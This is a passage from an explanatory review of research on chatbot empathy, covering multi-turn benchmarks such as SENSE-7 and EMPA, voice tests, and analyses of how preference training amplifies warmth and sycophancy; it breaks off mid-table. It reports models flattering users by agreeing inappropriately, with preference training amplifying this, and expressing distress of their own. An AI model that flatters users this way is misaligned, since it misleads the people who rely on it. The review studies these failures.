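Coaching didn't make participants write like chatbots. The opening of Gueorguieva and colleagues' template appeared in about 13% of conversations and became no more common with coaching. Kumar and colleagues also measured how much each message differed in meaning from the most similar one by another participant, with 0 meaning no difference. Randomly chosen human conversations averaged 0.44. When GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models took the supporter's role, they averaged 0.18 to 0.20, so the uniformity isn't confined to older models.

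The top-scoring tenth of human conversations fell in between, at 0.35 to 0.38. Good supporters sounded more alike than poor ones, partly because everyone was scored on the same six behaviours, but they still varied nearly twice as much as the models.

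## Testing whole conversations

A chatbot can write good individual replies and still fail to ask about what it doesn't know, remember what the user told it, change its approach when something isn't working, or give advice while the advice is still useful. Evaluators can't judge these abilities from a single reply.

### Five good replies in a bad conversation

Suppose the woman waiting for her biopsy result first writes at 4:20 pm. The chatbot says that waiting like this is agonising and offers a breathing exercise. She replies that breathing isn't helping and that her mother died of breast cancer at the same age. The chatbot says it is very sorry and understands why that makes today more frightening, then suggests breathing out slowly with a hand on her chest. When she says that the clinic shuts at five and she keeps looking at the clock, it says it makes sense that every minute feels endless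 and recommends a cup of tea in another room. When she says that her daughter won't come downstairs, it reassures her that one bad moment doesn't undo years of love. At 5:10 she writes that the clinic has closed and nobody rang. The chatbot says it is so sorry and that this must feel crushing after a whole day of waiting. It suggests that she ring the clinic first thing tomorrow and tonight call someone who knows her well, perhaps her mum, even though she has already said that her mother died.

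A rater who saw only one of these replies would see the chatbot name a feeling, treat a worry as reasonable and make a gentle suggestion. Even the last reply could get top marks from a rater who hadn't read the second message. But the chatbot never asked whether she had rung the clinic, suggested breathing exercises again after she said they didn't help, forgot that her mother was dead, and told her to ring ten minutes too late.

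Researchers can measure some of these failures directly. Zhan and colleagues, who found that models repeat their tactics about twice as often as human supporters, call one of their measures "stickiness". It is the probability that a tactic appears in a turn, given that it appeared in the turn before:

stickiness of T = P(T appears in this turn | T appeared in the previous turn)

If a supporter validates in ten turns, and eight of those are followed by another validating turn, the stickiness of validation is 0.8. Some repetition is fine, since a frightened person may need reassurance more than once. Timing is harder to measure. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) warns that models may validate too early, too often or without enough evidence, such as by calling someone's fear understandable before they have mentioned being afraid. The researchers built a separate system to detect when validation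 is due. Averages can also hide a failure halfway through a conversation, so *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tracks scores turn by turn across generations of GPT models.

### SENSE-7 and the users' own ratings

SENSE-7 is the most detailed record of how users themselves judge a chatbot's empathy during a conversation. Suh and colleagues grouped ideas from earlier empathy scales into seven categories and wrote one statement for each.

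| Category | What the user judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Does it recognise my feelings? | "You sound frightened" |
| Cognitive understanding | Does it grasp my point of view and goals? | "You want the result today, whatever it is" |
| Response appropriateness | Does it adapt, including when to give advice? | "Shall we work out what to do, or just talk?" |
| Prosocial expression | Does it show concern and a wish to help? | "I want to help you get through this" |
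| Interest | Is it curious and attentive? | "What did the clinic tell you last week?" |
| Contextual understanding | Does it take account of my circumstances? | "After what happened to your mother, waiting is harder" |
| Relational continuity | Does it recall and use what I said before? | "You said breathing didn't help, so let's leave that" |

A rater of single replies could judge the first few categories reasonably well, but relational continuity makes little sense without an earlier message.

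Employees of a large technology company used an assigned chatbot whenever they wanted help over about four weeks. Of the 151 participants, 109 completed at least five conversations and the final survey. Their 695 conversations averaged ten turns. About 44% were information tasks, 30% were about personal issues and the rest were about problems at work. After each conversation, participants rated every reply from "very poor" to "very good", overall and on each category, or marked empathy as not relevant. Then they rated the conversation as a whole. They considered empathy relevant to only 46% of the replies.

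The four chatbots are old now. Two used the same version of GPT-4, one of them with a prompt about the seven categories. Another used Llama 2, and the fourth used GPT-3.5 with an extra step to record what the user wanted and what to remember. GPT-4 scored 0.35 points higher on the five-point scale with the empathy prompt than without it, after adjustment for the user and the task. Because Suh and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, the prompt probably caused most of that difference. Longer replies didn't get higher ratings.

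Conversations in which the user had marked at least one reply as poor in any category scored 0.66 points lower overall, after the same adjustment. The unadjusted gap was more than one standard deviation. Suh and colleagues take this as a sign that one poor reply can spoil a whole conversation. That is plausible, and if so, an average over replies would be a bad guide to how people feel at the end. But users rated the replies only after the conversation was over, so someone who was already annoyed may have marked a reply harshly. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer (11.7 turns against 9.5), and a conversation that is going badly may both last longer and contain more poor replies.

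Users' ratings on the seven categories rose and fell together so closely (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, where 1 would mean perfect consistency) that they may mostly reflect one general impression. Only 8% of the replies that users rated on every category were rated poor on one category and good on another.

Users' comments are more informative than these scores. One participant, who wanted to adopt leadership skills, asked for "simple steps to adopt", and the chatbot began to explain child adoption. The participant wanted to know why it hadn't asked what they meant. Another was worried about several projects and got seven suggestions. When the participant called this overwhelming, the chatbot apologised and listed three more, which the participant rated "poor" and called superficial. The chatbot told someone heartbroken about suing their own sister that it was unable to help and that they should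 talk to a professional. They accepted the advice but objected to hearing it before anything else. Remembering even a small detail could help. A participant worried about a dog's odd behaviour had mentioned cutting a walk short, and felt heard when the chatbot brought it up later.

Some expectations never appeared in the conversation. One participant marked replies down for not including videos, though they had never asked for any. Neither a third-party rater nor an LLM judge could have detected that expectation from the conversation. GPT-4o, given the full conversations and the seven definitions, matched the users' average rating to the nearest level 49% of the time. Always answering "very good" would have matched 47%. Its predictions fell within one level of the user's rating 96% of the time, but users rated so generously that always answering "good" would have achieved 97%. GPT-4o ranked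 conversations better than chance (a correlation of 0.37), but its ratings couldn't replace the users' own.

These users worked in technology and mostly liked AI, so a frightened patient might be less forgiving or have different needs. Each conversation was separate, so the study provides little evidence of how well the AI remembers someone from one week to the next.

### Empathy that fades, and a possible remedy

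Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, re-examined 672 of these conversations and collected the most common complaints. Users disliked phrases such as "As an AI" and being given solutions before the chatbot acknowledged how they felt. They said the chatbot seemed not to understand their present state when it repeated similar responses. They also noticed that its empathy tended to diminish after the early turns.

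A developer can ask for empathy in a system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation. Shayegani and colleagues compared this with "expert adapters", small sets of extra weights trained on example conversations while leaving the original model unchanged. They trained one adapter for each of four kinds of task, such as distressing personal situations or learning a skill, and tested conversations of two, six and ten turns on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini. The system prompt's effect weakened as conversations grew longer, probably because the instructions became a smaller and more distant part of the text the model was working from. The adapters kept much more of their effect.

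For distressing situations, Llama 3 scored 0.27 out of 1 unmodified, 0.66 with the system prompt and 0.87 with the adapter. No person rated any of these new conversations. Shayegani and colleagues wrote a description of good empathy for each kind of task, trained the adapters on conversations rewritten to fit it, and trained the scoring model to prefer the same kind of conversation. A high score therefore shows that the adapter learned the description, but not whether users would like the result. The researchers say that human evaluation is still essential.

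One of their examples gives some reason for doubt. After several turns about a cancer diagnosis, the user asks how a type of immunotherapy drug works. The adapted model explains, but also praises the user for "doing an amazing job" and promises support at every step. Some patients would welcome that, but others, on their third technical question, might find it as repetitive as the replies that people had complained about. The description for distressing situations, which covered cancer, also included an instruction to present the situation as much better than the user thinks. Keeping this up for ten turns makes a model more consistent, but it may also make the model worse.

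The same study reports that GPT-4, used as a judge, recognised users' average empathy ratings better than their ratings on any single category. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that models have a general idea of empathy more than a detailed grasp of its parts. The test can't really support that, because their prompt asked GPT-4 only whether the chatbot's messages were empathetic, and they compared this one answer with the users' ratings on each category. We would expect the answer to a general question to predict the average better than it predicts a category such as "relational continuity". Averaging several ratings also cancels out some of the noise in each. To find out whether a judge can tell the categories apart, researchers would have to ask it about each one.

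### Users who talked to people and to chatbots

Unlike SENSE-7, *The Illusion of Empathy: How AI Chatbots Shape Conversation Perception* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with human partners. (This is a different paper from Cuadra and colleagues' *The Illusion of Empathy?*.) Online workers read a news article, wrote a short essay about it and discussed it by text with either another worker or a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They then rated their partner. The analysis covers 59 conversations between people and 96 with a chatbot.

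| Rating of the partner | Human | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "Genuine empathy" (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Shared my emotions (0 to 4) | 2.37 | 1.62 |
| Saw my point of view (0 to 4) | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| Closeness (1 to 6) | 4.23 | 4.28 |

People rating their own conversations found chatbots clearly less empathetic than human partners, whereas blinded raters of single replies have mostly found chatbots more empathetic. Yet users rated the quality of conversations with chatbots higher, especially when they saw little empathy in their partner. The quality ratings cover only part of the data, including 25 conversations between people.

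Several differences could explain the reversal, and the largest may be the wording of the main question. Asking whether a chatbot has "genuine empathy" is close to asking whether it feels empathy, so someone can think its replies kind and perceptive and still answer no. The gap was much smaller for seeing the user's point of view than for sharing emotions, as one would expect if people were judging what a machine can have. People could also tell they were talking to a chatbot because each of its messages began with "Bot:", and such labels lower ratings even when the words stay the same.

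The chatbot also had less opportunity to impress. Its prompt told it to be highly empathetic but to write at most two sentences, which rules out most of the usual validation, paraphrase and advice. Participants discussed an upsetting article rather than a personal problem, and two people who have just read the same article can honestly compare reactions. The human partners were fellow online workers with time to chat, unlike the hurried doctors in many of the single-reply studies. Liu and colleagues also removed about 18% of conversations as irrelevant or disruptive, which may have excluded some of the worst human partners.

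The label can't easily explain the whole gap. GPT-4o also scored the humans higher, at 4.98 against 4.10, without being told which partners were chatbots. This is weak evidence, because its scores barely correlated with the users' (0.07 overall) and it could sometimes guess which partner was a machine. Programs trained on EPITOME labels rated the chatbots higher than the humans on expressing warmth but much lower on expressing understanding of what the other person felt. Without a group of users who believed they were talking to a person, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the words rather than the label. Still, for a company whose users know they are talking to a chatbot, this design is closer to real use than a blinded comparison.

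### EMPA and the simulated user

Running a month-long study for every new model is expensive, so some researchers replace the user with another language model. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) do this in *EMPA*, which scores the path a conversation takes.

Each simulated user has a written profile with a history, a current crisis and a list of what would and wouldn't help. One user, Lin Xiaoyue, is 23 and has quit her job to study for a graduate entrance exam, but her mock exam scores have stalled. She wants someone to understand why the goal matters to her. She doesn't want study tips, and slogans about hard work irritate her. The tested model isn't given the profile, so it has to infer what she needs from her messages. A second model, the judge, scores the tested model's replies against the profile. A third, the director, can release one of the user's memories, change the pace or end the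 conversation.

Before the conversation starts, the judge turns the profile into three numbers, which are the user's unmet needs for understanding (cognitive), emotional support (affective) and motivation or a sense of agency (proactive). Suppose that the woman waiting for her result starts with needs of 8, 16 and 16. The overall size of her need is the length of that vector:

√(8² + 16² + 16²) = 24

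Dividing each need by 24 gives the most useful direction for a reply: (0.33, 0.67, 0.67). The judge then scores a reply on each need. Competent work earns 1 point and a real breakthrough earns 3, while mistakes cost 2 points or, if severe, 4 or 5. The useful work done by the reply is its scores multiplied by the direction and added up:

useful work = 0.33 × cognitive + 0.67 × affective + 0.67 × proactive

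A first reply that accurately validates her fear scores (0, 1, 0), which gives 0.67 units of work. If the chatbot consoles her in the same words for the third time, the judge can give it 1 point for validation but takes off 5 for repeating a formula. The judge must also penalize it on the other two needs for an empty display of empathy. The scores become (−2, −4, −2) and the work is −4.67, enough to cancel seven good validations. The scores update her needs after each round, so the best direction changes during the conversation. A conversation succeeds if the total work passes a threshold and either her needs are nearly met or the chatbot has kept working in the right direction.

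The final score gives 40% of the weight to the outcome, 20% to efficiency (roughly, useful work per turn and how directly the model got there) and 40% to stability. It isn't a percentage and can exceed 100. These are some of the results on 30 scenarios, with the three parts worked out from the published components:

| Model | Outcome | Efficiency | Stability | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 113 | 121 | 94 | 107.2 |
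| Gemini 3 Pro | 104 | 104 | 94 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 102 | 97 | 93 | 97.6 |
| Seed 2.0 | 104 | 60 | 85 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 23 | 41 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 21 | 14.3 |

Seed 2.0 reached about the same outcome as Gemini 3 Pro but took a much longer route, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to rounds of safe reassurance that made little progress. GPT-4o's score near the bottom is more surprising, because people in Wenger and colleagues' studies rated its single replies above human ones. Good single replies may not make a good conversation, or EMPA's simulated users may respond well to different replies than real people do.

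### Whether simulated users resemble distressed people

Zhang and colleagues point out that language models playing users tend to be too cooperative. They therefore made half of the 30 simulated users hard to reach, instructing them to reject generic comfort. This makes the test harder, but not necessarily more realistic. Most people in SENSE-7 rated their conversations "good" or "very good", and real people in distress might be grateful for a phrase that Lin Xiaoyue would reject. They might also go quiet, misread a reply, lie about how they are or leave the conversation because a child has come in. Few people have needs as stable and clearly ranked as those in a profile.

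Zhang and colleagues started from real conversations, which a paid team had held over a long period. A language model picked out the passages that called for empathy, and in a manual check of 200, it was right 91% of the time. But the check covered only the choice of passages, not whether the simulated users react as the original people would have.

They also tested whether the scores change when they should. In 251 cases they kept the reply unchanged but altered what the user needed, so that a fitting reply should have become a poor fit. The score for useful work fell in 73% of cases, by 1.22 on average, but the median fall was only 0.17, so the score often hardly moved. When they replaced 98 replies with gushing, sloganising or jargon-filled ones, scores fell in 82% of cases, by 4.36 on average. The judge therefore detects empty empathy fairly well, at least in examples written to be empty.

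The top score also seems too high. Claude 4.6 Opus's efficiency figures imply about 4.8 units of useful work per turn, and the scoring key allows at most 5.2. To average that, nearly every reply would have to be a breakthrough on all three needs, which a therapist probably could not manage. Either the judge's scores were too high or the simulated users responded more readily than their profiles suggest.

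Researchers still need to have real people talk to the same models and check whether the ranking stays the same. Zhang and colleagues report human review only as a small supplementary pilot. Until someone does the larger comparison, EMPA is useful for finding faults such as endless reassurance, but much less useful for predicting which chatbot would help a distressed person most.

### When the chatbot can hear and speak

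People increasingly talk to chatbots aloud, and a transcript loses information carried by the voice. A shaking voice, for example, can change the meaning of "I'm fine, honestly." *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that accept audio, using 1,885 pairs of a recorded remark and a short written context. Some pairs keep the recording and change the context, while others keep the words and context but vary the actors' tone between amused, angry, disgusted and neutral.

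Changing the context altered the models' replies much more than changing the tone did. On a scale from 1 to 6 for how well replies were tailored to each version, GPT-4o scored 4.4 to 4.9 when the context changed and 2.2 when only the tone did. The other four models that could speak showed the same pattern and scored at most 3.1 for tone. Qwen-Audio, an older model, scored 4.6, but mostly because it described the recording instead of answering the speaker. So a chatbot that accepts speech may still respond mainly to the words.

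The models' voices were mostly flat, even when the words were supportive. Human listeners generally preferred the delivery of two Qwen models to GPT-4o's, while model judges tended to prefer GPT-4o's. On a three-point scale, the best model judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, though the rule was lenient and counted many ties as agreement. On a five-point scale, a model judge listening to the audio agreed with people only 43% of the time. Giving it a written description of the voice didn't solve the problem, because the descriptions tended to call the delivery calm and empathetic whether or not people heard it that way.

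AEQ-Bench tests one spoken reply at a time. A flat voice might bother people more after twenty minutes than after one sentence, or they might stop noticing it. Finding out would require turn-by-turn ratings of spoken conversations, like those SENSE-7 collected for text.

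## Finding out whether training on human feedback is the cause

Readers tend to rate warm replies highly, and developers train chatbots on people's choices between replies, so this training is a plausible cause of the chatbots' warmth. The hypothesis is that annotators choose the warmer of two replies more often than not, the reward model learns to score warmth highly, and RLHF then makes warm replies common. Any of these steps could fail. For example, annotators may care much more about accuracy, or the reward model may learn to reward length instead of warmth.

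### Other possible sources of the warmth

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton (2026) attributes AI models' empathy to the "wisdom of the crowd" in the human writing they learn from. If he is right, training on human feedback isn't necessary to produce it.

Thornton could be right about where the model learned to console, but that alone wouldn't explain why it consoles so reliably. A base model imitates one person's reply at a time rather than an average of them, and that reply could be cruel. Something has to make the model favour kinder replies, and that could be a later stage of training.

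Supervised fine-tuning may be that stage. If the people who write the example replies usually start with a line of sympathy, the model will learn to do the same.

Developers may also make a model's character warm on purpose. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful". Such design choices can affect the example replies, the instructions to annotators and the system prompt. Because design isn't a separate stage of training, its effects should show up as differences between developers, or as a change when one developer changes its mind. OpenAI made such a change when it toned down ChatGPT in March 2026.

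These explanations predict different results for the same model at different stages:

| Main cause of the warmth | Base model | After SFT | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices between replies | As mixed as human writing | Little warmer | Much warmer |
| Human writing | Already warm, if set up to write as a supporter | Little change | Little change |
| Example replies | As mixed as human writing | Much warmer | Little change |
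| Deliberate design | As mixed as human writing | Depends on the developer's aims | Depends on the developer's aims |

A real chatbot's warmth probably has several of these causes, so it is useful to measure how much each stage adds. This is hard with base models, because one may score low on empathy only because it didn't write a reply.

### How training amplifies a preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a theorem for how much a behaviour should change when developers train a model on a reward. They study sycophancy, but the theorem covers any behaviour that can be scored between fixed limits, including validation.

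RLHF normally starts from a model that has already been through SFT. (Shapira and colleagues call this starting point the "base policy", which is confusing, since it usually isn't a base model.) Training tries to raise the average reward without moving the model too far from where it started, so it maximises:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A large β makes the penalty on this distance small, so training can change the model more.

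At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. That condition fixes the new probability of every reply:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

A reply's weight is exp(β × reward). Z is the average weight of the starting model's replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now let g be 1 if a reply validates the person's feelings and 0 if it doesn't. The share of validating replies after training is the starting model's average of g × weight, divided by Z. Subtracting the share before training gives:

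change in share = [average(g × weight) − average(g) × average(weight)] ÷ Z

The part in square brackets is the covariance of g and the weight. It is positive when validating replies tend to have higher weights than other replies. So a behaviour becomes more common if it is correlated with high reward among the replies that the model already writes, even if annotators don't like the behaviour itself. For example, if validating replies are also clearer, and annotators choose them for their clarity, validation will increase.

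Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 replies validate, and that the reward model gives each of these one point more than it gives the other 70. At β = 1, each validating reply has e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of another reply:

(30 × 2.72) ÷ (30 × 2.72 + 70) ≈ 54%

At β = 2 the ratio of the weights is e² ≈ 7.39, and the share rises to 76%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which developers widely use to turn choices into rewards, a one-point lead means annotators choose the validating reply over another 73% of the time, so a lead of this size isn't extreme.

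The final share depends heavily on the starting share. With the same one-point lead and β = 2, a behaviour that starts at 1% reaches only 7%, and one that never occurs stays at zero. Human feedback and Thornton's explanation are therefore compatible, because an earlier stage has to supply the warm replies that the reward then makes common.

However, a reply can win most of its comparisons and still get a below-average reward. Suppose annotators compare a consoling reply to the woman with ten other replies. They prefer it to nine of them 60% of the time, but 99% of the time they prefer the tenth, which tells her to ring the clinic before it closes. The consoling reply wins 54% of all comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, it scores about 0.4 points above each of the nine and 4.6 points below the tenth, so it is about 0.1 points below the average of the ten. Gentle training on these rewards would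 make the consoling reply slightly rarer.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the mechanism on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Next, they had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. With more replies to choose from, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

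This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least for sycophancy. The exact formula assumes unlimited preference data and perfect training, which no developer has. To apply it to empathy, we would also need to know whether reward models score empathic replies higher, which the experiment didn't measure.

### Whether annotators choose the warmer reply

The closest evidence on annotators' choices comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study published in October. The study used an LLM judge to score how agreeable each reply was in three public collections of preference data, on a seven-level scale from strongly challenging the user's claims to explicitly endorsing them. It then checked whether the reply people had chosen was more agreeable than the alternative.

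| Dataset | Who made the choices | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Chosen reply less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

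The gap is positive in all three but small, and ties are the most common result. The gap is often largest where agreement is appropriate. When the user made a valid factual claim, for example, the gaps were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

That conclusion fits Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena. For users' invalid claims about moral or personal matters, such as who was to blame for a quarrel, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's gap for these claims was larger than its gap for valid factual claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more when they judge replies to their own messages, as Chatbot Arena's visitors do. The results fit that conjecture, but the three collections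 also differ in their messages, models and instructions.

A small gap in annotators' preferences can still have a large effect if training optimizes strongly for reward. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF's annotators chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.35 points. If a model gave agreeable replies 30% of the time and they all had that lead over its other replies, the share would rise to 38% with weaker optimization (β = 1) and 72% with stronger optimization (β = 5). With Community Alignment's figures, it would rise to only 32% and 41%. This calculation is rough, because real replies don't fall into two groups with a fixed lead, but it shows why we can't tell from the gaps alone how much training changes a model.

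The bigger problem is that agreeability and empathy are different things. Suppose the woman writes that the clinic's silence must mean that she has cancer. "Of course you're terrified, but clinics run late for all sorts of reasons" expresses empathy but would get a low agreeability score because it challenges her claim, while "Yes, that's probably what it means" would get a high one. Annotators might therefore strongly prefer empathy even though these figures barely show it, or they might have no preference for it at all. The datasets are public, so researchers could test this directly by labelling tactics such as validation and paraphrasing in the chosen and rejected replies, then comparing pairs of similar length and accuracy.

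Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a training experiment, using an LLM judge in place of human annotators. From a list of 3,602 values, they picked 20, including empathy and supportiveness, because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. Claude Opus wrote two sets of marking instructions for each value, one that prioritised the value and one that prioritised its opposite. The prompt given to Claude Opus didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the instructions rewarded it. The instructions for supportiveness, for instance, rewarded replies that "validate" the user's views and penalised replies that challenged the user.

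The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps on the judge's scores. Copies whose judge put the value first agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for copies whose judge put the opposite first. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to nearly 3 at the end.

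So training can amplify a bias that nobody intended, although the effect here was modest even for values chosen to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. Unexpectedly, the copy trained to suppress empathy still agreed inappropriately slightly more often than a copy with a neutral judge. The experiment measured agreement, and no person chose between replies, so it is evidence about the last step of the hypothesis and not about whether annotators prefer warm replies.

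### Comparing the same model at different stages

The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish versions of their models from before and after each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes these versions for its OLMo models. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) used three versions of OLMo-2 7B: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after DPO.

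Their benchmark measures "goal displacement", which happens when a reply offers warmth in place of the help the user asked for. To detect it, a rater ignores every sentence that only offers support and looks at what remains. The consoling reply to the woman waiting for her result would fail, because almost nothing would remain. The same reply would pass if it also told her to ring before five.

Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios that vary in whether the user is distressed and whether there is a hard constraint, meaning a fact that rules out the obvious answer. A 62-year-old who wants to become an airline pilot, for example, faces a retirement age of 65. In scenarios with distress but no constraint, empathy is what the user wants, so the scoring is reversed and a reply fails if it offers unrequested solutions. These are the failure rates for OLMo-2:

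| Scenario | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress only (empathy is the right response) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| Constraint only | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Distress and constraint | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Neither | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |

After DPO, the rate of displacement fell by about three-quarters in scenarios where a distressed user also needed practical help. In the 35 scenarios where the user only wanted empathy, failures went from 11 to 12. Neither result fits the simplest version of the hypothesis, that preference training mainly teaches a model to console people. If it did, DPO should have made displacement worse in the first group and improved the replies in the second.

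DPO may still have made the model's replies warmer, because the benchmark doesn't score warmth itself. Warmer replies would pass if they also contained more practical help. To check, researchers would have to count the supportive sentences that the raters ignored.

The drop from 91.4% to 31.4% after SFT appears to strongly support the example replies as the cause, but it is unclear how much they taught the model about consoling people. Ariel and Laban warn that the base model's output was often incoherent or not a reply at all, which the judges counted as a failure to give empathy. SFT clearly taught the model to answer people, and this may account for part of the drop.

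Two LLM judges produced the scores in the table. Human raters scored 25 replies from each version, pooled across all four kinds of scenario, and found displacement in 24% of the base model's replies, 32% of the SFT model's and 4% of the DPO model's. These samples are very small, but the improvement again appears at the DPO stage. Most of the preference labels for OLMo-2 came from a language model rather than people, so this isn't strictly a test of human feedback.

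Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern. Between its base and finished versions, displacement fell from 46.2% to 12.3% in scenarios with both distress and a constraint. The failure rate in empathy-only scenarios went from 42.9% to 34.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The finished version had been through all its later training, so comparing the two versions can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

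The same benchmark provides indirect evidence of what people prefer. Among 15 models with a Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on visitors' votes, higher-rated models displaced less when there was a constraint (a correlation of −0.71). People don't seem to reward warmth that replaces help, though more capable models probably both win more votes and detect more constraints. GPT-4o was an exception, with a high rating and a displacement rate of 17%.

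Many finished models still offer solutions to people who only want to be heard. Frontier models did this in 8% of the empathy-only scenarios and small open models in 32%. Nearly every reply that fits the usual template also contains advice. Together, these findings suggest that annotators may often reward advice, even when the user would rather have sympathy.

Less displacement doesn't imply less sycophancy either. In a separate test, Ariel and Laban added social pressure to users' messages, such as pleading or asking for no criticism. Sycophancy rose by 66 percentage points on simple tasks and 49 on complex ones, while displacement rose by 2.5 points on simple tasks and didn't rise on complex ones. A model can flatter someone's plan and still explain how to carry it out, so the OLMo-2 results don't contradict Shapira and colleagues' finding that preference training can increase sycophancy.

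### Emotional language before and after training

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, comes closer to measuring warmth itself by comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The test gave models the same task with and without emotional context and counted the social elements they added without being asked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the base model scored 0.12 and the finished one scored 0.14. On three other traits, such as resilience under stress, the two versions differed by 0.4 to 0.5. Jeong suggests that sociability may be set during pretraining and that later training barely changes it.

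That would support Thornton, but the evidence is weak. It comes from one pair of models, and a program scored them mainly by counting keywords. The highest sociability score among the ten models tested was only 0.38, and the finished Llama was among the lowest, so it is poorly suited to showing which training stage adds warmth. Jeong calls the result suggestive.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, found that later training had a much larger effect on a different kind of emotional language. They studied how often models express distress of their own, for example by calling themselves failures after a user repeatedly rejects their answers. Because base models may not reply at all, they compared base and finished models by writing the opening of a reply and having each model continue it.

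The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed broadly similar amounts of distress. Later training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the conversation opened neutrally, 6% of the finished Gemma's continuations were highly distressed, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo. The researchers then trained Gemma with DPO on only 280 pairs of calm and distressed replies, which cut the share of highly distressed replies from 35% to 0.3% across their tests.

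The study shows that similar base models can end up with very different emotional styles, and that a small amount of preference training can change that style drastically, though a model expressing its own despair is not the same as empathy for a user. A claim that "RLHF makes models warm" therefore needs to name the developer and the data. It seems unlikely that Google intended Gemma to express despair over arithmetic.

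In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for emotion inside a finished model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion they calculated a vector, a pattern of activity that distinguishes stories about that emotion from stories about the others. Activity along the vectors also changed in situations that didn't name an emotion. For example, when a message described taking a painkiller for back pain, the activity changed as the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous.

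Sofroniew and colleagues then gave the model twelve messages from users in emotional situations, such as the death of a dog or a son's graduation, and measured the activity just before it replied. Vectors for emotions such as sadness and pride were active for the messages that matched them, but the "loving" vector was active for all twelve. They interpret this as consistent with a tendency to reply empathetically. In other experiments, artificially strengthening particular vectors changed the model's behaviour, so these patterns do influence what it writes.

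They argue that a model learns emotion concepts in pretraining, because predicting what a person will say often depends on how that person feels. Later training teaches the model to write as an assistant, which it does using those concepts. This supports Thornton's view that the raw material comes from pretraining. But we can't tell from activity along the "loving" vector in a finished model which stage of training made that concept so prominent in its replies to users. That activity also isn't evidence of felt empathy, and the researchers say the patterns don't imply any subjective experience.

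### Rewarding empathy on purpose

Developers can deliberately increase empathy scores by training a model with a reward. An early example, *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), trained a small model, T5, on the EmpatheticDialogues conversations. Its method, EmpRL, uses three classifiers to label replies on the EPITOME dimensions. The reward is higher when the labels for the model's reply are closer to those for the reply a person wrote.

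The reward is for matching the human listener's level of empathy, not for showing as much empathy as possible. If the listener asked no questions, the model does best by asking none. Ma and colleagues report that the method brought the model's empathy levels closer to the human ones and improved its replies in both automatic and human evaluations.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, built their reward on Barrett-Lennard's empathy cycle. The model first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. LLM judges score whether the analysis identifies what the user feels and why (resonation), whether the reply conveys this (expression), and whether the user would probably feel supported (reception). The reward combines the three scores, each between 0 and 1, with a harmonic mean:

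reward = 3 ÷ (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

One low score lowers a harmonic mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. A reply with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an average of 0.7 but a reward of 0.54. Another judge takes off points for flattery, repetition and rambling.

The researchers started from a finished model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared this reward with other kinds of training. An LLM judge scored the results on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence.

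| Further training | Overall score (0–100) | Warmth (0–20) |
|---|---|---|
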